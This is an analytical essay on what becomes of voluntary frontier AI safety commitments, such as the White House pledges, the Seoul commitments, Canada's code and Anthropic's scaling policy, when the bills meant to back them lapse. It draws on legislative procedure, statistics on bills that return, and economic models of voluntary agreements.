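# What happens to frontier AI safety commitments when the laws meant to back them fail

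## The commitments and the laws that were meant to back them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Since 2023 the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, have made public promises about how they will test these models, protect them from theft, report on them and, in extreme cases, hold them back. These promises, known as safety commitments, carry no legal penalties of their own. Governments collected many of them while preparing laws on the same subjects, but often those laws were never passed. Some bills died when a parliamentary session ended or an election came, California's governor vetoed another, and other plans ended when governments changed. The promises, drafted as interim measures, remained in place indefinitely.

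The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 applied them to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". That wording comes from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI policy documents. Under this definition, an unchanged model can stop counting as "frontier" once competitors overtake it.

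### Three kinds of instrument

Some commitments are promises to a government. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more companies signed over the following year. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the text. The commitments originally covered only models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023. The first is red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do. For every major public release of a covered model, the companies promised to draw on independent experts as well as their own staff, and to look at biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the model's capacity to copy itself.

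Governments have also written voluntary codes and standards. Companies join Canada's code, which dates from September 2023, by signing it. Under the version in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023), developers promise third-party audits before releasing an advanced system to the public. Australia followed a year later with a standard of ten "guardrails", addressed to every organisation in the AI supply chain rather than to signatories.

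A safety framework is a company's own document naming the model capabilities it treats as dangerous and describing what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic currently promises in its policy to keep at least its present level of protection, including filters on dangerous requests and security controls, on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

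The practical difference is that a company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, while it can abandon the White House commitments but not rewrite them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, was the policy's ninth version in under three years. Anthropic logs the changes publicly, which it is not obliged to do because the policy is voluntary.

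### What a statutory backstop adds

A statutory backstop is a law, in force or expected, that imposes duties if companies do not make or keep voluntary promises. Unlike a promise, it can set a penalty, give somebody outside the company a right to check compliance, and stop the company from changing the terms alone.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is an example of a modest legal backstop. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), reserves its main duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Breaking a commitment in the framework is therefore against the law as well as embarrassing,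 but the maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold.

SB 53 relies mostly on reports to check whether developers comply. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report concerns to the Attorney General. It does not require developers to let outsiders test their models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, records that in July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire a third-party evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. Illinois has since approved a bill with such a requirement.

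A Californian developer may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the legislature can remove the duty to have a framework. A company not bound by such a law can weaken its framework or drop it entirely without telling the public.

### Promises written as a bridge

Several of the commitments were explicitly temporary. The companies that made commitments to the White House intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In its preface, the administration described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

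Canada was just as explicit about linking its voluntary code to planned legislation. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) describes the code as a "critical bridge" to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before a parliamentary committee. The first nine guardrails in the Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) closely followed the wording of the mandatory ones it was then proposing, so a company following the standard would have been preparing to comply with the law. The Seoul commitments have no clause linking them to planned legislation.

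Read literally, the White House clause extends the commitments indefinitely if legislation fails, because it ends them only when a law takes effect. But "intend" is a weak verb, and the document gives nobody the power to hold a company to it.

### Four things that can survive separately

Whether a commitment has survived the loss of its law depends on which part of it one looks at: the text, which may have been withdrawn or changed; the signatories, who may join or leave; the conduct of the companies; or the public institution that tests models or monitors the promises. Some of these can change quickly while others stay the same.

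Canada's code is still online, but its wording has changed. In 2023 its measures applied "in advance of binding regulation pursuant to" the planned Act. By June 2026 those words were gone from the page published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, though the promise of third-party audits remained. Australia's standard is also still online, under an Australian Government notice that simplified guidance from October 2025 "evolves" it. The White House text is now on an archive site, but no one formally withdrew it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the later rescission of President Biden's executive order on AI did not undo the companies' commitments.

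The number of signatories can make a code look more successful than it is. Canada's code had 14 signatories in November 2023 and 46 by March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), and it still had 46 in June 2026. They include a bank, a payments network and the body that regulates Quebec's estate agents, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

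Conduct is the hardest of the four to observe. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The agreement, the companies and the institute were all still in place at the time. Most promises get less scrutiny than this. Wang and colleagues had to grade companies on the White House commitments from the companies' own publications, so a score of zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had not disclosed what it did.

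Institutions can outlive the policy that created them, sometimes under another name. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart became the AI Security Institute. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government, based on their agreements with the US institute. By mid-2026, CSIS reports, CAISI had added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so one of the practices had spread even though the policy text had been archived.

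### Why a kept promise proves little

A company may keep publishing safety reports after a bill fails for reasons other than its promise to do so. Customers may want the reports, or a law elsewhere may require them. The company may also have promised only what it was already doing.

The White House commitments illustrate each difficulty. All sixteen companies reported on their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies that sell models will describe what they can do. Many earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. The first companies to sign also tended to do better than those that signed later. Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments more closely. If that is right, their good practices led them to sign rather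 than resulting from it.

Laws elsewhere also make it harder to separate voluntary commitments from legal duties. Williams and Freund note that the risk reports Anthropic now promises are broadly similar to those that SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for. Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework to meet its statutory duties, so one company can have a voluntary document and a legal one that largely overlap. CSIS describes a "coevolution" of the rules and the commitments between 2023 and 2025, in which the same few companies, and often the same experts, worked on both.

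The same problem applies to broken promises. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development, citing both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason influenced the decision.

Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish, six months after making a commitment, an account of what they did about each item, partly to show whether they changed anything. Governments have rarely asked for this. Without such accounts, the best evidence comes from companies keeping promises that are expensive and that no other law or customer requires. For example, a Canadian signatory that paid for an outside audit after the Act had failed would be stronger evidence than a dozen companies describing their products.

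### The argument over voluntary commitments

Supporters see voluntary commitments as an early stage of regulation. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes how this would work. Individual companies adopt internal policies, governments and industry turn these into shared commitments, and the workable parts become best practice. If too few companies follow best practice, legislators write it into law. Aviation developed this way, with airlines adopting safety practices through industry associations and federal rules later building on them. Wildeford favors patience because good rules are hard to write in advance, and a practice that has worked voluntarily gives legislators some evidence that it will not backfire.

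SB 53 fits this account well. The California legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that reporting was too uneven to leave voluntary. CSIS sees the same pattern across the American states, where bills that matched industry practice passed and more demanding ones failed. This supports the theory, but if legislators enact only what companies already do, voluntary practice determines the most the law will require as well as the least. CSIS calls the agreed measures a "minimum common denominator".

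Courts may also give promises legal force. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and judges often look at what comparable companies do when deciding what was reasonable. Wildeford draws here on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which examines what liability for harm can do before and after regulation arrives. If most developers have publicly adopted a safety practice, that could count against one that skipped it, even without a new statute. This route is considerably limited because a negligence suit normally has to wait until somebody is hurt. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, with qualifications, as the main legal basis for liability in this field. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) also concludes that liability is inadequate on its own, and in some respects "actively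 perverse", when society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have powers to investigate before harm occurs.

Others argue that commercial pressure weakens any promise that nobody enforces. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, published just after the Seoul summit, argued that companies could break such commitments without serious repercussions and that profit motives would erode even sincere ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also objects that the companies define safety, assess themselves against that definition and interpret the results. When one company lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

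A reader of the newsletter objected that "without serious repercussions" was too simple. A company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to its employees and regulators. It may face claims for deceptive advertising if it used the promise to sell a product, or for misleading shareholders if it is listed. Large organisations also find it easier to create a safety team than to dismantle one. These are real deterrents, but they depend on somebody noticing the broken promise, and they are hard to compare with the disadvantage of falling behind a rival.

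Anthropic's reversal is the critics' strongest example. The company had said it would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An executive told TIME, in a remark relayed by Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund read the episode more kindly, though they admit their first reaction was rather negative. The old pledge had an escape clause, Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, and in their view an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not have kept. They also worry that other developers will copy the retreat without the new reporting that came with it. Their defence is reasonable as a judgement of one company's candour, but they concede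 the critics' general point that the promise gave way when keeping it looked likely to put the company at a disadvantage.

Both camps treat voluntary commitments as temporary. Wildeford expects them to need binding rules behind them, and doubts that AI will have decades to get there, as aviation did. The two camps disagree about how long the commitments can hold without a law, which depends partly on whether a failed bill is likely to come back.

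## How bills die and how often they return

The steps needed to revive a failed bill depend on how it died. Sometimes one motion is enough. More often, someone has to introduce a new bill and win every vote again, and after an election that task may fall to a different government with other plans.

### How proposals lapse

In Canada, a government can kill its own bills through prorogation, in which the Governor General ends a parliamentary session on the prime minister's advice without calling an election. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *The Parliamentary Cycle*, a government bill that has not yet received Royal Assent, the formal approval that makes it law, is "entirely terminated". In the new session, the government must start again as if the bill had never existed. Committees also cease to exist, so the members who heard evidence on a bill may not be the ones who examine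 its successor.

The House can make an exception by reinstating a bill at the stage it had reached, either by unanimous consent or by adopting a motion after notice and debate. A Speaker's ruling published by the House of Commons of Canada calls reinstatement "an extraordinary procedure", although governments have asked for it many times, and in 1977 and 1982 the House amended its rules to permit it. Reinstatement can be contentious even when the same party stays in power. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Peter Milliken 2001*, when Paul Martin's ministers moved to reinstate the previous session's bills in February 2004, an MP objected that Martin claimed to lead a "new Government". The Senate has no reinstatement rule of its own. Courthouse Libraries BC, a legal library service, explains that if the Senate passes one of its old bills again in the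 same form, and the bill reaches the House within the first sixty days of the session, the House can restore it to the stage it had reached there.

Since 2003, bills from Canadian MPs who are not ministers have survived prorogation, which ends a session of parliament. They resume at the start of whatever stage they were in, so a backbencher's AI bill could survive when the government's own lapses. Dissolution, which ends the whole parliament before an election, makes both kinds of bill lapse, and whoever wins would have to introduce a new one.

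In Britain, ministers have been able to carry some government bills over into the next session since 1998–99 if MPs agree, according to the Institute for Government. The minister has to propose this before the session ends. Under the Commons rule, set out in UK Parliament's *Carry-over of bills*, MPs decide at once if the minister moves the motion on the day of the bill's second reading, its first main debate. Bills cannot be carried over across a dissolution. If a government has not carried a bill over, it can introduce the same text in the next session, but proceedings start from scratch, according to the UK government's *Carrying Over Bills* (2024).

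British backbenchers have a harder time reviving bills. After the assisted dying bill fell in 2026, its supporters' best hope was for a sympathetic MP to come high in the ballot that allocates debating time. They also considered the Parliament Act 1911, which in limited circumstances lets the Commons pass a law without the Lords' consent. Rozenberg reports in *Assisted dying revived?* that this procedure has succeeded only seven times in 115 years, and never for a private member's bill.

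Unpassed bills in the US Congress remain pending for the full two years of a Congress and then lapse, with no equivalent of reinstatement or carry-over to the next Congress. Any AI bills still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse then. In South Korea, bills carry over between sessions of the National Assembly but lapse when its four-year term ends. In both countries, a lapsed proposal can return only as a new bill.

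A veto stops a bill that legislators have already passed, so its text and the compromises behind it remain available. Legislators can try to override the veto, but Congress seldom succeeds. Figures in *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024), a statistical series from the Brookings think tank, add up to 454 regular presidential vetoes between 1947 and 2022, which exclude bills left unsigned after Congress adjourned. Congress overrode 50 of them. Legislators can instead write a version that the president or governor will sign, as California's did with their AI bill.

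Executive orders are easier to revoke and restore than laws. A new president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress, and a later president can reissue it. In the meantime, federal agencies lose the order's instructions but keep the work they have already finished.

A promised bill that no minister introduces leaves the least behind. It has no stage to return to, no voting record to show who supported it, and often no published text. It may not even be clear when the bill has failed, because a government can go on promising it for years. Legislative statistics exclude such promises because they cover only bills that have been introduced.

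### How many bills pass, and how many come back

Most of the available figures come from the US Congress. According to Brookings, members introduced 15,234 bills and joint resolutions in 2021–22, and 362 of them, or 2.4 per cent, became public laws. In 1947–48, 906 out of 10,797 did, or 8.4 per cent. These rates slightly understate success because members often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and only one of the pair can become law.

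The number of bills enacted has fallen further since. The Congress of 2023–24 enacted 274, the fewest in modern history, and its successor had enacted 101 after 534 days, according to the legislative data service Legis1. Recent Congresses have nearly doubled their totals after that point, so the final number should be considerably higher. Meanwhile, the number of introductions has risen. At the pace of the current Congress's first fourteen and a half months, members would introduce more than 23,000 pieces of legislation, the most since 1977–78, TribLive calculated from GovTrack data.

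It is harder to say how many failed bills come back, because official statistics treat every bill as new and researchers must decide when two bills are the same. A strict test counts a bill as reintroduced only if the same sponsor has used the same title before. By this test, among House bills from 1979 to 2015, about 27 per cent of the bills a member introduced had appeared before by the member's tenth year. Reintroduction is therefore routine, but the figure is a share of bills introduced, not bills that failed, so it does not give the chance that a particular dead bill will return. The test also misses bills that return under new titles. Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard's proposal to protect the jobs and incomes of domestic abuse survivors had five titles between 1996 and 2013, so a title search counts it as five proposals.

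Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, compared the content of bills instead. They took a stratified random sample of 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–90, looked for identical or nearly identical bills in other Congresses, and followed each proposal until it passed or disappeared. Most were on the agenda for only a short time. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that the famous bills that returned for decades until they passed are unusual.

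*Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025), which matched the text of House bills from 2003 to 2023, found that members were more likely to reintroduce bills with more cosponsors, especially when support had come early or from members of the relevant committee. Bills that had received public and media attention were also more likely to return.

Reintroduced bills are less likely to become law than new ones. Among House bills from 1979 to 2015, the odds of enactment fell by about a fifth each time the same member reintroduced a bill, after controlling for the sponsor's party, seniority and committee posts and for the bill's prominence. The most plausible explanation is selection, since the easy bills pass the first time and the difficult ones are left to be reintroduced. Bills that nearly passed may be an exception. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) found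 that many of the bills that died on the Senate floor after clearing the House and a Senate committee became law in later Congresses. Only 54 bills died at that stage in 2017–18, and 24 in 2021–22.

No comparable return rates seem to exist for Canada, Britain or South Korea. The 2012 edition of the UK government's guidance, *Carrying over Bills*, has an appendix of bills that governments carried over, but calculating a rate would also require a list of the bills that died. For Canada there are individual cases, such as the online harms bill lost in January 2025. *Prorogation's Digital Impact*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, identifies that bill as the government's second attempt.

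### Provisions that pass without their bill

All of these counts track bills, but a policy can move from one bill to another. Good Authority's *Why bill success is a lousy way to keep score in Congress* describes bills as "vehicles" for policies. Congress has to pass certain bills every year, including the one authorising defence programmes, and members use them to enact proposals that would never get a vote of their own.

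Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call these proposals "hitchhikers". They used software similar to a plagiarism detector to find complete bills that became law inside other bills over two decades. Their LegBranch summary, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, reports that hitchhikers accounted for about half of all bills enacted. Sponsors of hitchhikers were more likely than other successful sponsors to belong to the minority party. The count is conservative because it leaves out bills that passed only in part and text that resurfaced in a later Congress.

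Bills increasingly pass inside other measures. In *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues examined 30 years of laws and found that more bills now pass this way than on their own, with large differences between policy areas. Volden and Wiseman's Senate figures show how quickly this has changed. They cover the small minority of Senate bills that got beyond committee, about 550 in each Congress.

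| Fate of Senate bills that got beyond committee | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law on their own | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Passed the Senate but did not become law | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |

Laws have also become longer. According to Brookings, the average public law was 2.5 pages long in 1947–48 and 24 pages long in 2021–22. Congress passed 60 per cent fewer laws in the later period, but they filled almost four times as many pages in total, so counting laws alone overstates the decline in legislation.

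Whether a failed AI bill appears to have returned can depend on whether one counts bills or provisions. Suppose a bill has five provisions: developers must publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and they face fines if they do not. The bill dies at the end of a Congress and nobody reintroduces it. A year later, Congress puts the incident reporting and whistleblower provisions into the annual defence act. A count of bills would miss this, as would a search for hitchhikers, because only part of the bill passed, and in a different Congress. A count of provisions would record that two of the five became law. Even that may overstate how much survived. Without the auditor and the fines, the government would depend on developers to report on themselves, and the bill's sponsors might reasonably say that they had lost the parts that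 mattered.

The health reform that President Obama signed in 2010 is a large-scale example of a law that shares ideas with failed bills. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) compared each section of the act with each section of every bill that had failed in the same Congress, and found hundreds of connections. One major provision, on transparency in nursing homes, came from a Republican's bill, although no Republican voted for the act. *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress* (Gelman) traced each idea in seven landmark laws further back, to the first version proposed in Congress, and found dramatic differences between the laws.

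Text matching can wrongly link two bills whose drafters both copied a third document, and it can miss a bill that restates an old idea in new language. The first error could be common with AI bills, which often borrow from companies' published commitments.

### Why the general rates say little about AI

There appears to be no dataset on how often failed AI bills return in any country. The general rates are a poor substitute because they average very different kinds of bill. Many are minor, and members introduce others to please constituents or take a public position, without much expecting them to pass. The share of bills that become law also varies by subject. About 10 per cent of House bills on public lands introduced between 1973 and 2002 became law, compared with 1.3 per cent of those on social welfare.

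In the House data for 1979–2015, the odds of becoming law were more than six times those of an ordinary bill for minor bills, such as those naming buildings or transferring small plots of land, other things being equal. For bills prominent enough to appear in a standard annual review of Congress, the odds were about twelve times higher, although the review's editors presumably choose bills partly because they have made progress. A frontier AI bill might be prominent or it might be one of dozens that nobody notices, and 2.4 per cent is not a sensible starting estimate for either.

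Government sponsorship makes the American figures even less useful for other countries. Few bills in Congress have an administration committed to passing them, whereas a Canadian or British government bill normally has the cabinet behind it and often a majority in the lower house. When such a bill fails, it is usually because the government ran out of time, changed its mind or lost office. Its chance of returning depends mainly on which of these happened. Fasken thought that a Canadian cybersecurity bill lost in January 2025 had better prospects than the others because it was further along and had cross-party support.

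### Policy windows

The most influential account of when policy proposals get taken up is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon describes three "streams" that run mostly independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as needing action, often because of an accident or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anybody in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration, public mood and pressure from organised interests.

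A policy window opens when a change in the problem or politics stream gives advocates a chance to act. They have to join the three streams by attaching a ready proposal to a problem people care about while politicians will support it. Kingdon's term for people who do this is "policy entrepreneurs". If no workable proposal is ready, the window may close before anyone can write one.

Windows close for other reasons too. The crisis may leave the news, or a minister who supported the bill may change jobs. Advocates may try once, fail, and give up. A window can also close because people believe they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have. A voluntary code can have this effect by reducing the pressure to legislate, though it may also give the drafters of a later bill something tested to work from.

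Some chances to revive a bill come on a timetable, with a new legislature, an annual budget or the expiry of an existing law. Others depend on events that nobody can schedule, which may have nothing to do with the bill. Senator Pete Domenici had campaigned since 1996 for a law making insurers cover mental illness like other conditions. In the summer of 2008, negotiators had nearly agreed a compromise when it stalled. On 29 September, the House rejected the government's bank rescue. Congressional leaders revived the rescue by attaching it to the more popular mental health bill, and both became law within days.

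The main criticism of Kingdon's theory is that it explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. Once a bill has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and favourable politics, and say the window was open. If the bill fails, the historian can say one of the three was missing. Without a way to identify an open window beforehand, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

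Kingdon's defenders reply that he meant to describe probabilities and constraints, which a theory can do without forecasting dates. Scheduled windows are at least partly predictable, and anybody can check in advance whether a detailed proposal exists and who in government supports it. This defence is fair but limited. The theory gives good reason to think that a bill which ran out of time with its supporters still in office has better prospects than one whose sponsors lost an election. But it provides no estimate of how much better, so a company deciding whether to keep an expensive safety promise would still have to guess how likely the law is to come back.

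## Why a company might keep or drop a promise once the threat of law fades

Economists who study pollution have studied for almost thirty years why profit-seeking companies restrict themselves when no law makes them. Their usual answer is the regulatory threat, meaning how likely companies think it is that a binding law will pass. Later models and some of the evidence suggest that companies also have other reasons. If the threat were the only reason, safety commitments would weaken whenever the bills behind them failed.

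### The basic model

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a bargain between a regulator and a polluting company under the threat of legislation. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides from a college in Delhi, contains a simple version in which the regulator offers the company a voluntary standard. If the company refuses, the legislature may pass a mandatory standard or do nothing.

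Let V be the cost to the company of the voluntary standard, M the cost of the mandatory one, and p the probability that the legislature acts. A company that accepts pays V. A company that refuses pays M if the law passes and nothing if it does not, so on average it expects to pay p × M. It accepts when

V ≤ p × M

Suppose a mandate would cost a company 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of passing. The company will accept any voluntary standard that costs up to 60. If the bill fails and the chance of another passing falls to 10 per cent, the most it will accept drops to 10. A company that had agreed to spend 50 would now refuse the same offer.

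Spending 60 voluntarily may achieve more than 60 per cent of what the mandate would, because a company free to choose its own methods can usually find cheaper ones. The regulator also has a minimum, since it will not accept a deal worth less than its chance of getting the law. In an exercise in the slides, the best mandate would require 80 units of pollution reduction at 20 per unit, while voluntary reductions cost 10 per unit. With a 50 per cent chance of legislation, the company's maximum is 80 units and the regulator's minimum is 20. (The slides give lower answers, apparently because of an error in calculating the best mandate.) If the chance falls to 10 per cent, the maximum falls to 16 units and the minimum to about 4. A government whose bill has failed therefore has less bargaining power and also has reason to accept a weaker deal.

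Each company in an industry would prefer the others to do the work. A law normally binds the whole industry, so a company that promises nothing still benefits if its competitors' promises prevent the law. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can prevent an agreement. But an agreement is still possible, according to Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000). When a government threatens a tax unless the industry as a whole meets a target, some companies gain by taking part even if the rest do nothing.

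The model explains only why a company signs. It ends once the company has signed and the legislature has decided not to act. To apply it to a company whose promise is still in place after the bill has failed, one has to ask again whether the company would sign, this time with a lower p. That seems reasonable for safety commitments, which companies can abandon at any time, but some of the costs have changed by then.

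### Recalculating for a company that has already signed

A company in this position has usually spent some of the money already. Other laws may require part of the remaining work, and breaking a public promise can be costly in itself. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, allow for work that a company will do whatever happens. If R is the cost of that work, the company accepts when

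V ≤ p × M + (1 − p) × R

To continue the example, suppose the company promised a programme costing 50 and had spent 30 on staff and equipment when the bill failed, leaving 20 to pay. A future law would require the same work and more, at a total cost of 100. The 30 already spent would count towards compliance, so the company would have to pay another 70. The table assumes a 10 per cent chance of a new law throughout.

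| The company's position after the bill fails | Cost of keeping the promise | Expected cost of dropping it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has spent nothing yet | 50 | 10 | Drop |
| It has spent 30 | 20 | 7 | Drop |
| It has spent 30, and a foreign law requires 15 of the remaining work | 20 | 20.5 | Keep |
| It has spent 30, no foreign law applies, and breaking the promise would cost 15 in lost customers and staff | 20 | 22 | Keep |

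Money already spent on a promise does less to make a company keep it than one might expect. It lowers the remaining cost of keeping the promise, but it also weakens the threat of a future law, because the company would already be partly in compliance.

The foreign law changes the decision by a margin of only half a unit, and the company would have to do three-quarters of the remaining work anyway. An outsider who saw the whole programme continue could easily credit the promise with all of it.

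In the last row, reputation alone is enough to make the company keep its promise, provided that people would find out if it didn't. If the chance of anyone noticing were only one in three, the expected loss of 15 would shrink to 5, the total cost of dropping the promise would fall to 12, and the company would drop it.

*Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* (Segerson, 1998) gives a fuller condition that includes sales, subsidies and liability for harm. If there is no subsidy and no prospect of a law, the company takes the safety measure when the extra net revenue from safer products, plus the fall in the damages it expects to pay, is at least as large as the cost of the measure.

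Suppose the remaining 20 of spending would bring in 9 of extra revenue and cut the chance of an accident from 5 to 2 per cent, and that an accident would cost the company 400 in damages. The lower risk saves 12 in expected damages, so the total benefit is 21 and the company continues even though p is zero. But if it expects the courts to make it pay only half the damages, the benefit falls to 15 and it stops. Segerson thinks partial payment is normal, since victims may not sue, may be unable to prove what caused their injury, or may find that the company cannot pay.

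Whether keeping a safety promise helps sales depends on whether customers can judge safety. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its safety even after repeated use, as with pesticide residues on food. Segerson concludes that markets reward safety poorly in such cases, and that companies will invest too little in it unless the government offers money or makes a credible threat. Much of frontier AI safety looks like this. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but not how well its developer protects it from theft.

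### Promises that forestall a law

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the company responds to a threat that somebody else controls. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), companies act first and can change the threat. Campaigning for a law is expensive because people have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. If a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign certain to win it would cost 30, the public gains 70 by campaigning. Companies can prevent the campaign by volunteering something worth 70 to the public.

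In this model, a stronger threat of law does not always make companies do more. If campaigning is very expensive, nobody will campaign, so companies do nothing. If it is very cheap, companies may also do nothing, because only a promise almost as strict as the law would satisfy the public. Between these extremes, companies volunteer less as campaigning becomes more expensive. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, voluntary action leaves both companies and the public better off than a law would, partly because both avoid the cost of a political fight.

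This result assumes that companies make changes they cannot undo, such as building cleaner technology into their factories, and safety commitments do not meet that assumption. Maxwell and colleagues note that reversible changes would not commit companies to anything and so would not influence campaigners. A rational public would not call off a campaign in return for a document that a company can rewrite next month. Glachant (2004) modelled agreements that are not legally binding and found that they never achieve the best outcome for society, but sometimes do better than the law that a heavily lobbied legislature would pass.

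The threat of a law may remain after a bill fails if the group that campaigned for it still has its staff, its allies and a finished draft, because trying again would take less money and effort than the first attempt. If the group has disbanded or moved on to another subject, companies can worry less about a new law, even if the government would still like one.

### Why a weaker threat can sometimes produce more effort

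Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, dispute the common view that only a strong and credible threat gets companies to act. Their model has an industry, an environmental group and a regulator who would propose a mandatory effort level of 0.5. The industry's cost is the square of its effort, so the mandate would cost it 0.25. The group campaigns only if its expected gain exceeds its costs. To prevent a campaign, the industry must volunteer an effort of 0.5 minus the ratio of the group's costs to the chance that the bill passes. The industry does this if it costs less than risking the bill.

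With campaign costs of 0.05, their equations give these results:

| Chance that the bill passes | Effort needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of facing the bill | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.20 | Volunteers 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.13 | Nothing |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Volunteers 0.17 |
| 5% | None | None | None | Nothing |

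When the chance of a law is 80 per cent, the industry expects to lose, so it saves a little by settling with the group. At 50 per cent, the group would still need a large offer to settle, and the industry has an even chance of avoiding the law, so it takes that risk instead. At 15 per cent, the campaign is barely worth starting, so a small concession is enough to stop it. The industry therefore makes more effort when the chance of a law falls from 50 to 15 per cent, whereas the simpler model predicts that it would make less.

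Companies may also be unsure how easily a group could mount a campaign. In simulations with a 90 per cent chance that any bill would pass, Lyon and Maxwell made the industry less and less certain of the group's costs while keeping the average the same. The industry raised its effort from 0.32 to 0.37 when campaigning was expensive on average, in case this group could do it cheaply. When campaigning was cheap on average, effort fell from 0.45 to 0.39, because the industry gave up on deterring most groups and did only enough to deter one with high costs.

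These examples use numbers chosen for convenience, and nobody knows which row of the table describes AI regulation in a given country. The model also assumes that voluntary effort is a sunk investment, so a company in it can never break a promise. This makes the model more useful for explaining why companies make modest new promises after a bill fails than for predicting what happens to the old ones.

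Governments have their own reasons to seek promises once the threat of law fades. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) describes voluntary programmes as a weak tool that regulators use when they cannot get a law. In their model, the regulator proposes a pollution tax, which is less likely to pass if it would cost the industry more. If the tax fails, the regulator can still offer subsidies to companies that adopt cleaner technology.

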